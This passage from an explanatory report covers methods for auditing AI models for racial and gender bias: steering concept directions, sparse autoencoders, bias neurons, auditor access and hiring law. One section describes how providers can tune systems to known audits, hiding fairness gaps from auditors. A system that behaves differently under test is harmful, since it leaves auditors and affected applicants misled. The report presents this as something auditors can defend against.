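| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude in the main text that the internal signals nevertheless differed between groups, but their appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores either. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average score was between 34.9 and 35.1 for all four combinations of race and gender. The hiring experiment therefore shows that the expertise direction can change decisions, but not that it carries a hidden racial or gender bias. The prompts also lacked the company details that brought out gaps in the earlier study, so the results don't rule out bias in real use.

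Steering a model along a direction can change its decisions even if differences along that direction don't explain the decisions it normally makes. Steering Llama-3-8B towards "expert" raised its hiring rate, but among the unaltered résumés, the rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than the accepted ones.

### Does a steering effect show racial bias?

Cyberey and colleagues repeated the trial task with a different way of signalling race in the text and a different race direction. They derived the new direction from texts in which people wrote once as themselves and once as someone of another race. The table shows the effect on the conviction rate in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the conviction rate is higher for Black defendants, or that it rises as steering moves towards "Black".

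| Model | Dialect changed in the text | Race stated in the text | Steering, direction from dialect | Steering, direction from racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The values in the two steering columns always have the same sign, which the researchers count in the method's favour. But Saul-7B's result falls from 19.66 with the first direction to 4.62 with the second. The two directions came from different layers and had different scales. These differences probably explain part of the drop, and they mean that neither number is a reliable estimate of the size of a racial bias.

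The directions of the effects are harder to explain. Stating that the defendant was Black made all four models convict less often, while steering towards "Black" made them convict more often. An explicit mention of race may trigger the models' training against overt discrimination, as it may have done in the original dialect study. But changing the dialect doesn't mention race, and in three of the four models it also had the opposite effect to steering, though the effects were small. Cyberey and colleagues suggest another explanation: the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one its dialect label indicated.

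The dialect direction may also carry formality or apparent education, and a model could use either when judging a defendant. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) found similar mixing in search models, where the parts of the network that carried gender also helped match words in the query to words in the document. Editing a direction built from gendered pairs could therefore change the word matching too.

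For Saul-7B, an auditor could report that the verdict depends on something associated with African American English, but the evidence doesn't show that the model convicts Black defendants 20 points more often.

### The researchers' validity checks

The best reply to these doubts is to find real inputs that produce the same effect as steering. Cyberey and colleagues did this for gender in credit scoring. They took first names from US birth records, calculated the share of babies with each name who were girls, and added the names to the loan applications. The names' positions along the models' gender directions correlated with those shares at 0.70 to 0.82.

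The table shows the difference in the rate of "bad" ratings. Negative numbers mean that men got more of them.

| Model | Gender stated | Names at least 90% one gender | Most one-sided names only | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Using strongly gendered names brought the results closer to the steering figures. For Fin-Llama3, it also brought the two methods into agreement on direction, with both showing a bias against men. This is good evidence that steering had found a dependence on gender that real inputs could trigger. But the effects shrink quickly when the test includes names less strongly tied to one gender, so the steering figure is closer to a worst case than to the gap typical applicants would experience.

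The researchers also checked whether steering on gender disturbed the use of legitimate information. For each variable x, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the variation in the model's output y that it explains:

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with up to 0.02 for stating gender and up to 0.07 for adding names. This suggests that steering left the model's use of financial information largely intact. However, the check can't detect a side effect that shifts every applicant's output equally. If the gender direction also encoded some information about wealth, for example, steering might lower every applicant's predicted risk by 3 points. That would change neither variance, so S would stay the same.

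The name test covers gender in credit scoring, so it doesn't validate the race directions in the trial task. Most of the corresponding evidence from real inputs in that task counts against them.

### Activations that no applicant would produce

Steering may also put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under assumptions they consider realistic, almost no activation steered with a difference of averages exactly matches an activation that a real prompt produces. They searched for matching prompts on three language models and found none.

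The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Prompts consist of separate words, so they can produce only a scattered set of points in activation space, and even slight steering will almost certainly land between those points. A real prompt with nearby activations could still lead to the same decision. The distance between the steered activations and those of real prompts is what matters for an audit.

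Large changes to a model's activations are riskier than small ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that small shifts can change one behaviour, while large ones push activations out of the region the model learned in training and damage its general abilities. In tests with simple calendar arithmetic, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering in a straight line moved activations outside their natural region. Steering along the curve of that region produced outputs closer to the model's normal ones.

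In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

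The researchers then took 32 approved applications with White names and steered them towards the average for Black names. Steering at the highest strength in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Steering rejected applications with Black names towards the White average had much less effect.

That strength was 40 times the average difference between the two groups. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the push was about 40% of their size. Changing an applicant's name moves the activations only about a fortieth as far along this direction, and it changed very few decisions. The experiment shows that the model could use the race direction if it were greatly amplified, but not that the model disadvantages ordinary applicants with Black names.

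As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built directions from pairs of names within the same racial group. These directions flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect was not just a reaction to any change of name. But they were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same strength produced a smaller change. A stricter control would give all the directions the same length.

### Closing the internal gap may not close the gap in decisions

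Neutralising can also mislead an auditor who checks only the activations afterwards. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to recommend books, films and games to users with identical histories, changing only a line such as "The user is a woman". They measured how much this changed both the activations and the recommendations.

In a further test, steering the activations to reduce the internal difference shrank it by a factor of up to eight, but the two lists of recommendations became less alike in every condition. A likely reason is that much of the internal difference had no influence on the recommendations, while the steering disturbed something that did. Even without steering, the correlation between the internal difference and the difference in recommendations rarely exceeded 0.22.

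An auditor who uses either test should therefore add some controls:

1. Build the direction from at least two different sets of texts, and report both results.
2. Repeat the test with random directions and with directions from pairs within the same group, all scaled to the same length.
3. Plot where real inputs fall along the direction, and keep the steering within that range.
4. Look for real inputs, such as strongly gendered names, that produce the same change in decisions.
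5. After neutralising, run the counterfactual pairs again. Report the remaining gap for each prompt separately, along with each group's selection rate and any loss of accuracy.

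## Breaking a model's decision into features

An auditor has to decide that race or gender is worth testing before steering or neutralising it. With white-box access, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can remove that requirement. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can interpret. The auditor lists the features that most affect the decision, works out what each one represents, and looks for any that should be irrelevant.

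This method exposed a severe gender bias in a small classifier and removed nearly all of it. In language models reading hospital notes, an SAE revealed disturbing associations with race, but removing the race features barely changed the models' answers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a network's activations rarely has a clear meaning. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, so each number contributes to many concepts. But any one input involves only a few concepts, and an SAE takes advantage of this. It writes the activations h at one layer as

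h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature, and f is how active that feature is on this input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training minimises

‖ε‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error keeps the reproduction accurate, and the penalty λ keeps most features at zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K most active features. The SAE learns its features without being given a list of concepts.

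Suppose one layer of a classifier holds two numbers, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). A nurse's biography produces the activations (2.2, 1.6). The SAE can write this as 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving the feature (0, 1) at zero. It could also use 2.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1), but the feature strengths would then add up to 3.8 instead of 3, so the first version has the lower penalty.

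To find out what a feature stands for, a person or a language model reads the texts on which the feature is most active. Here, the feature (1, 0) might be most active on descriptions of hospital wards, and the feature (0.6, 0.8) on "she" and women's names.

### Measuring a feature's effect on the decision

An active feature may have no influence on the output, so the auditor switches it off and records the change:

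effect of feature i = m(x) − m(x | fᵢ = 0)

Here m is a number taken from the model's output, such as its score for "nurse". If that score is the second activation plus 0.5 times the first, the biography, with activations (1, 2.2), scores 2.7. Removing the "woman" feature changes the activations to (1, 0) and lowers the score to 0.5, so the feature's effect is 2.2. Removing the "hospital ward" feature instead lowers the score to 2.2, so its effect is 0.5. The auditor has found that the classifier relies mostly on gender without testing for gender specifically.

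An SAE can have tens of thousands of features per layer, so switching them off one at a time is slow. A common shortcut multiplies each feature's activity by the slope of the output:

effect ≈ fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features at once. In the example, the slope for "woman" is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1, and 2 × 1.1 gives the exact answer because the score is linear. Real networks are not linear, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the shortcut underestimates effects in the earliest layers. They therefore used integrated gradients instead, with ten steps between zero and the feature's full activity.

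### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues used these effects in a method called SHIFT, which removes unwanted features from a classifier. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that relied on gender could behave identically on this data to one that relied on profession.

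1. The researchers trained SAEs on general text for every layer of the language model.
2. They estimated each feature's effect on the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
3. They read the texts on which each feature was most active, and the words whose probability changed most without it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, mostly because they concerned gender.
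4. They set those 55 features to zero for every input.
5. They retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The 55 features stayed off, so the retraining could not bring them back.

The evaluation used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that ignores gender should predict gender correctly about 50% of the time.

| | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst-group accuracy |
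|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Removing the 55 features fixed most of this, and retraining then made the classifier perform almost as well as one trained on unbiased data. The average understates the benefit of retraining, because without retraining the classifier was still wrong about nearly a quarter of the people in its worst group.

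The researchers also tried removing the 55 features that most affected gender predictions on the balanced set. This method uses information an auditor would not have. Average accuracy was the same as when people chose the features, but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%. Single neurons were much less useful than features because almost none had a recognisable meaning, so the researchers could not judge which to remove.

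The concept bottleneck, a simpler alternative, makes the classifier decide only from how closely each biography matches a list of named concepts. It achieved about four-fifths of the improvement in profession accuracy that SHIFT did without retraining. An auditor who can list the concepts that should matter for a job may therefore get much of the benefit without an SAE. SHIFT is more useful when nobody can write that list.

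### Knowing what a feature stands for

SHIFT depends on a person recognising the unwanted features, and Marks has doubts about that step. People interpret a feature from the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely. This is a behavioural test of one part of the model, so it has the usual weaknesses of behavioural tests. The text that activated one of the 67 features had no clear pattern, and only the words the feature made more likely, such as "himself" and "beard", linked it to men.

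Gender is also an easy case, because a feature for women's names looks irrelevant to classifying professions. Marks's harder example is a model that should judge whether statements are true but instead predicts what well-informed people believe. Its features for "true" and "believed to be true" would be hard to tell apart because they would be active on almost the same texts. A hiring model poses a similar difficulty if one feature represents competence and another represents whatever past supervisors mistook for competence.

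Automated labels can be poor even for the most influential features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model described the 100 most important features of an SAE, and another used each description to predict which texts would activate the feature. On Pythia-1.4B, a larger relative of the model used for SHIFT, these predictions had an AUC of only 0.551. The AUC rose to 0.732 when the researchers let one dominant direction in the activations bypass the SAE. The SHIFT researchers interpreted their 67 features themselves, which would not be practical for thousands.

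An SAE also leaves part of the activations unexplained. In the SHIFT experiment, this error, ε, accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations. If a bias runs through ε, the auditor can measure its effect but can't use the SAE's features to tell what the bias is.

### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied SAEs in a more realistic setting. They gave hospital discharge summaries to the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models and trained a probe to predict from the SAE features whether each patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

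The most predictive feature in both models was one for African American identity. On its own, it predicted patients' race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It was active on the words "Black" and "African American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it was also active on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. The researchers had chosen race in advance, but they discovered associations with it that they had not listed.

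The researchers first had to relabel the features. A public database described one as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in the hospital notes it was active on heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as highway development, was active on terms such as "bypass". An auditor who relied on the existing labels would have misread both.

To test whether the race feature affects decisions, Ahsan and Wallace increased its activity while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. Each response had to include the patient's race, a judgment of whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and an explanation. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

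A keyword search found no explanations that mentioned race as a reason. In one example, the model's original explanation was that nothing in the patient's note suggested a risk. With the feature increased, its explanation was the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

The increases of 51 and 80 points overstate what would happen to real patients. Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other notes to choose the steering strength that produced the most "yes" answers without garbling the text. The feature is also active on mentions of violence and arrest, so increasing it may directly suggest that a patient is violent, whatever their race. The comparison with the feature for white patients is more informative than either figure, because it shows the effect isn't a general reaction to steering.

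### Removing the race features

Ahsan and Wallace then switched the feature off to see whether this reduced bias. In a simple task, the models generated a fictional patient with a given condition. The table shows the share of 500 fictional patients who were Black.

| Condition | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Race feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
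| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing one feature worked better than the prompt for all three conditions. The researchers then tried tasks closer to clinical work. In one task, the models read a real patient's note and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In another, they read a scenario in which the patient should receive pain medication and decided whether to give it. Each case had two versions that differed only in the patient's stated race.

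Bias is the gap between the two versions in logit("yes") − logit("no"), where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer. The gaps were statistically significant in all five combinations of model and task, and ranged in size from 0.15 to 0.51. If a model were evenly split between "yes" and "no" for a white patient, a gap of 0.51 would raise the chance of "yes" to about 62% for a Black patient. The smaller model was more willing to give pain medication to Black patients, so the gaps did not always disadvantage them.

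This time the researchers removed every feature whose description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The racial gap did not change in three of the five cases. In the other two, it fell by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of the original gap, and by 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, about a sixth. Removing race features from five layers at once worked no better.

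Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five cases. In the cocaine task, the instruction overcorrected and made the models more likely to say "yes" for white patients. A developer who wants to reduce this kind of bias should therefore try a prompt before an SAE, and test the result with counterfactual pairs.

### Why removal worked on one model and not the other

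Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is represented fairly locally in simple tasks, but is spread out and entangled with clinical concepts in complex ones. If a feature for kidney disease also carries information about race, removing only the features labelled "race" leaves that information in place, while removing the kidney feature as well would damage the diagnosis.

The classifier in the SHIFT experiment was an easier case than the Gemma models. It had one narrow task, and gender perfectly predicted the answer in its training data, so its decisions depended mostly on gender. The words that signalled gender, such as pronouns and names, have little to do with what a professor or nurse does. The Gemma models had no special training for the clinical tasks, and race influenced their decisions only slightly, alongside many legitimate considerations.

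The two studies also selected features differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Marks and colleagues ranked all the features by their effect on the decision and then read the descriptions. For the clinical tasks, Ahsan and Wallace chose features by their descriptions and then measured their effects. An auditor who chooses features by description will miss any that carry racial bias but are described in clinical terms.

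Counterfactual pairs offer a way to search for such features. Marks and colleagues give a version of the shortcut formula for two inputs, which for a pair of clinical notes becomes

contribution of feature i ≈ [fᵢ(Black version) − fᵢ(white version)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ

A feature contributes to the gap if changing the stated race changes its activity and its activity affects the answer. Ranking the features by their contribution would show whether the gap comes mostly from a few race features or from many clinical ones. If clinical features contribute most, the auditor has evidence that race is entangled with clinical information and reason to doubt that removing features would help much.

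Developers can also remove unwanted concepts during training with concept ablation fine-tuning, which switches off chosen directions so that the model has to learn the task without them. Ahsan and Wallace list it with SHIFT among methods for removing spurious correlations. It extends the idea behind SHIFT's retraining step, but the developer still has to identify the right directions, so entanglement would cause the same problem.

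### Silencing bias neurons

Researchers have also looked for bias in single neurons, without using an SAE. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied three models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, covering seven kinds of bias, including gender, religion and disability. They gave each model sentences with a gap, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and compared the probabilities of the stereotyped answer d₁ ("Women") and the alternative d₂ ("Men"). They then used integrated gradients to score each neuron's effect on the difference, in m steps from zero to its normal activation w:

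IG² = (w/m) × Σₖ ∂[P(d₁) − P(d₂)]/∂w, with each slope taken at activation kw/m

They silenced the neurons with the highest scores and tested the models on BBQ, whose ambiguous questions name two people and allow "unknown" as the correct answer. The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person) − 1]

| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
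|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama lost 85% of its measured bias, but also 10 points of accuracy on the general tests, so some of the apparent improvement may come from damage to the model. A model that chose between the two people at random would pick the stereotyped answer half the time, so its bias score would be 0 even if it never correctly answered "unknown". An auditor should therefore check whether accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose, and compare the result with the effect of silencing enough random neurons to cause a similar drop in accuracy on the general tests.

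Searching for bias neurons in one language may also miss bias in another. Gamboa and colleagues compared the top 500 neurons for each language and found that English and Chinese shared 30.6% of them in Llama, while Chinese and Filipino shared only 6.6% in Olmo. They suspect that models encode bias differently in languages with little training data. But their Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, so the choice of topics may explain some of the difference.

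The overlap between kinds of bias was larger, at up to 80.8%. Silencing neurons to reduce one bias could therefore change others, so the auditor should measure every kind of bias afterwards. Unlike an SAE, this method needs sentences about a named group from the start.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

An auditor who already knows which attribute to test can use an ordinary probe, which takes less compute than an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks. They used validation data to choose the best method for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. SAE probes were the choice for 14 tasks when included, and average performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when data were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong.

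They often did worse than ordinary probes on shifted data too. One feature identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. A gender feature found in English résumés might fail in the same way on résumés in another language.

Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, tested two systems that grade spoken English. They measured how closely the direction for an attribute lined up with the direction that raises the score, on a scale where 1 means no influence and lower values mean that the attribute raises the score. In one layer of a grader that reads transcripts, speaking Dutch as a first language had a value of 0.52. When they derived the direction from an SAE instead, the value was 0.92, so an auditor using the SAE would have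 seen little sign of influence.

The influence may be legitimate, because human examiners also gave Dutch speakers higher marks, by an average of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 6. The SAE made attributes easier for an auditor to read from the activations but weakened their measured effect on the score. It is trained to reproduce the activations, and that goal gives no priority to the parts that matter most to the decision.

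It is also unclear whether SAEs find the concepts that a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When the features differed realistically in how often they occurred, three of four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The list of features that an auditor reads could therefore omit an attribute that appears in few applications, such as membership in a small religious group.

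Korznikov and colleagues also froze parts of SAEs at random values and compared them with fully trained SAEs on language models. The partly frozen SAEs scored nearly the same as the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

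One standard test, spurious correlation removal, is based on SHIFT and measures how much bias disappears from a probe when selected SAE features are removed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that its scores sometimes got worse as an SAE was trained longer, and recommends against using it. This doesn't undermine the original SHIFT experiment, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly. But a vendor's good score on the test is weak evidence that its SAE will expose bias.

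### Using features to suggest tests

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most of the negative results concern known concepts, which the user names and the SAE has to detect or steer with. They consider SAEs much better suited to finding concepts that nobody has named, and propose using them to discover what influences hiring models and other high-stakes systems. Even the results on known concepts are in dispute, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) contends that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

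Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature, active mainly on punctuation, that distinguished human from AI-written texts in a dataset with an AUC of 0.82. When they checked how the texts ended, AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. But an ordinary probe could have led them to the same cue. When they ran one on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it can separate several cues that a single probe would combine.

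An unreliable feature does less harm when it is only used to suggest what to test, because the auditor can check the suggestion without it. Peng and colleagues point out that once a feature has suggested a concept, people can label the data for that concept directly and ignore the activations. For instance, the race feature in the hospital notes suggests testing whether a mention of incarceration changes a model's advice on pain medication. The auditor can add and remove the mention in several hundred notes and count the answers that change.

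## What access an auditor needs and what the law requires

Auditors need white-box access to steer a model or train a sparse autoencoder on its activations, and outside auditors seldom get it. The law does little to change this. New York City's hiring law, US federal discrimination law, California's employment rules and the EU AI Act deal mainly with outcomes, testing and documentation, and none requires testing how a model represents race or gender.

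### Four kinds of access

| Access | Findings it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether changing a name, dialect or college changes decisions | How large the gap is among real applicants |
| Records of real decisions and outcomes | Selection rates for each position, plus error rates and calibration if someone recorded the correct answers | What caused a gap |
| Weights and activations | Whether the model encodes an attribute, and whether changing it internally changes decisions | Whether the dependence affects real people |
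| Training data, labels and code | What the label measures, and whether another label or training run gives a fairer model | How the finished model treats new applicants |

An auditor can sometimes learn more from a model's outputs and related data than from its weights. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the bias in the health-care algorithm using its scores, its training label and patients' health records. The weights alone would not have shown that the label, cost, understates Black patients' needs.

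Godinot's draft thesis on auditing deceptive providers, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, notes that auditors can measure fairness with queries alone, although access to the weights or training data can make this much more efficient. Explaining a fairness gap often requires more than queries.

### The case for white-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only submit queries will miss too much. These auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and their results depend on which ones they think to write. They also can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased.

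One of their examples is a chatbot that may pander to users' political views. As evidence that it doesn't, queries can only provide individual cases in which it didn't pander. If a classifier could not tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike.

This example overstates how conclusive probes are. Kim and colleagues removed every linear trace of race from X-ray models' activations, but a more flexible classifier could still recover race. Casper and colleagues also cite sparse autoencoders as a promising tool, but they wrote before most of the disappointing results on them. The better reason for white-box access is that it lets an auditor intervene inside the model when inputs, such as scans, can't be edited convincingly, and look for influential features that nobody listed.

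Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. If the documentation shows that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, for instance, the auditor knows which social biases to test for first.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. They add that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the provider gives the auditor the same system it gives its users.

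### Trade secrets, security, cost and expertise

Developers worry that an auditor could leak their trade secrets or a model that others could misuse. Casper and colleagues think existing safeguards can deal with most of this risk. A developer can run the auditor's tests on its own servers without letting anyone copy the weights, and the auditor can first write those tests on a mock version of the model. Some internal measurements would still let someone reconstruct the weights, so developers and auditors need a way to settle disputes over particular requests.

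Auditors who need fuller access could work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors might pose no more risk than a developer's own employees if they worked under confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules like those that already bind financial auditors.

Developers' main reason to refuse access is that a thorough audit may uncover flaws that damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. Even perfect security would not remove that risk, so Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

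Cost and expertise are harder to deal with. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000 searching seven models for unlisted biases, using only queries. A white-box audit also needs people who can build a concept direction, run the controls and recognise a misleading feature. Godinot asks whether companies must pay audit firms millions of euros every year even when their systems have not substantially changed, but has no definitive answer.

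A reasonable compromise is to start with queries and outcome records, and to demand internal access if those leave a specific question open, such as what causes a racial gap in an X-ray model, or whether a gap reflects a legitimate skill, as a vendor claims.

### When the provider knows the test

A provider can tune a system to a known test, so that it does better on the test than in ordinary use. This can happen without intent to deceive, when a developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on a public benchmark. Auditors may also receive data that differ from what users see. Godinot recounts that researchers found TikTok's research interface lacked some videos available on its website and greatly understated how much people engaged with videos.

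*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how an auditor can use cases with known correct answers to check whether a system's responses are genuine. The auditor measures the gap in selection rates between groups and the share of answers that are wrong. If that share exceeds a threshold τ, the auditor has reason to doubt the answers. For example, if the best available models for a task are wrong 15% of the time, the auditor might set τ at 15%. A system that selects both groups at the same rate but is wrong 22% of the time may not be the one that ordinary users get, or it may just be a poor model, so the auditor would need to investigate further.

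The check works only if the auditor keeps the cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows exactly what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest. Even with private cases, their simulated providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognise whether a celebrity was smiling, increasing the number of cases from 100 to 5,000 shrank the gap a provider could hide towards zero. In the other three settings, including predicting employment from US census data, providers could still hide some of the gap.

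Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Hiring is likely to be harder because records of job performance are noisy. The records may also be biased, in which case a fairer system's outputs would match them less often and the system could look dishonest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest provider always passes, but an auditor of hiring software can't rely on that assumption.

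Auditors can protect themselves in several ways:

1. Keep the labelled cases private, and replace them once the provider has seen them.
2. Submit queries through the same channel as ordinary users, and spread them over time.
3. Collect decisions from real applicants, with their consent, and compare them with the answers the auditor received to the same applications.
4. Repeat the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call for continuous audits because a provider can change its model after passing.
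5. Confirm that the weights under inspection are the ones in use. Cryptographic methods can help with this, but they need the provider's cooperation and are not yet in wide use.

### Applicants whose race nobody recorded

Comparing groups requires data on each person's race or gender, which employers often lack, as they did for most of the pymetrics applicants. Applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't, so the missing data can distort the ratio in either direction.

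An auditor might estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates usually hide part of the gap. Suppose a model selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are equally large, and the estimate is right for a share a of each group. If the errors have nothing to do with the model's decisions, then

measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

With a = 0.8, the measured selection rates are 46% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 and the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.74. With a = 0.65, the ratio is 0.86 and the model passes the four-fifths rule. If the model penalises exactly the names that the estimate classifies as Black, the error can exaggerate the gap instead.

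Official data on workers' race are also becoming scarcer in the United States. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. The EEOC (2026) had published the proposal in July. The reports cover only employees, so the change does not stop an employer from asking applicants about race. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* notes that employers may still survey demographics, and that Colorado will require employers to report the data to the state from July 2027 even without the federal rule.

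EU data protection law restricts the processing of data on race. The AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems process such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force extend the legal basis for certain bias-detection work. Where no data on race exist, auditors can still use counterfactual pairs, which don't require anyone's actual race.

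### What the rules ask for

| Rules | Outcome ratios | Error rates | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Required, by race or ethnicity and by sex | Not required | Not required |
| US federal employment law (Title VII) | Common evidence, with no ratio fixed in the statute | Not required, but accuracy can support an employer's defence | Not required |
| California's employment rules | No fixed ratio | No fixed measure, but testing counts as evidence | Not required |
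| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No fixed ratio | Accuracy, including for particular groups where appropriate | Documentation, and source code on request in limited cases |

New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool without a bias audit from the past year, a public summary and notices to candidates. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) rules, auditors calculate an impact ratio for each racial or ethnic group and each sex. The calculation doesn't use information about who could do the job, so it can't reveal unequal error rates. The law sets no minimum ratio. An audit can satisfy the law with one ratio per group, pooled across positions, and miss the gaps in individual positions that Bommasani and colleagues found.

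The city's rules take their racial categories from the federal workforce report that the EEOC has voted to end, so the city may need to write the categories into its own rules.

Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers AI hiring tools like any other selection method. The National Women's Law Center (2026) describes the steps of a disparate-impact case, which doesn't require proof of intent. The worker must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts performance. The worker can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less harm.

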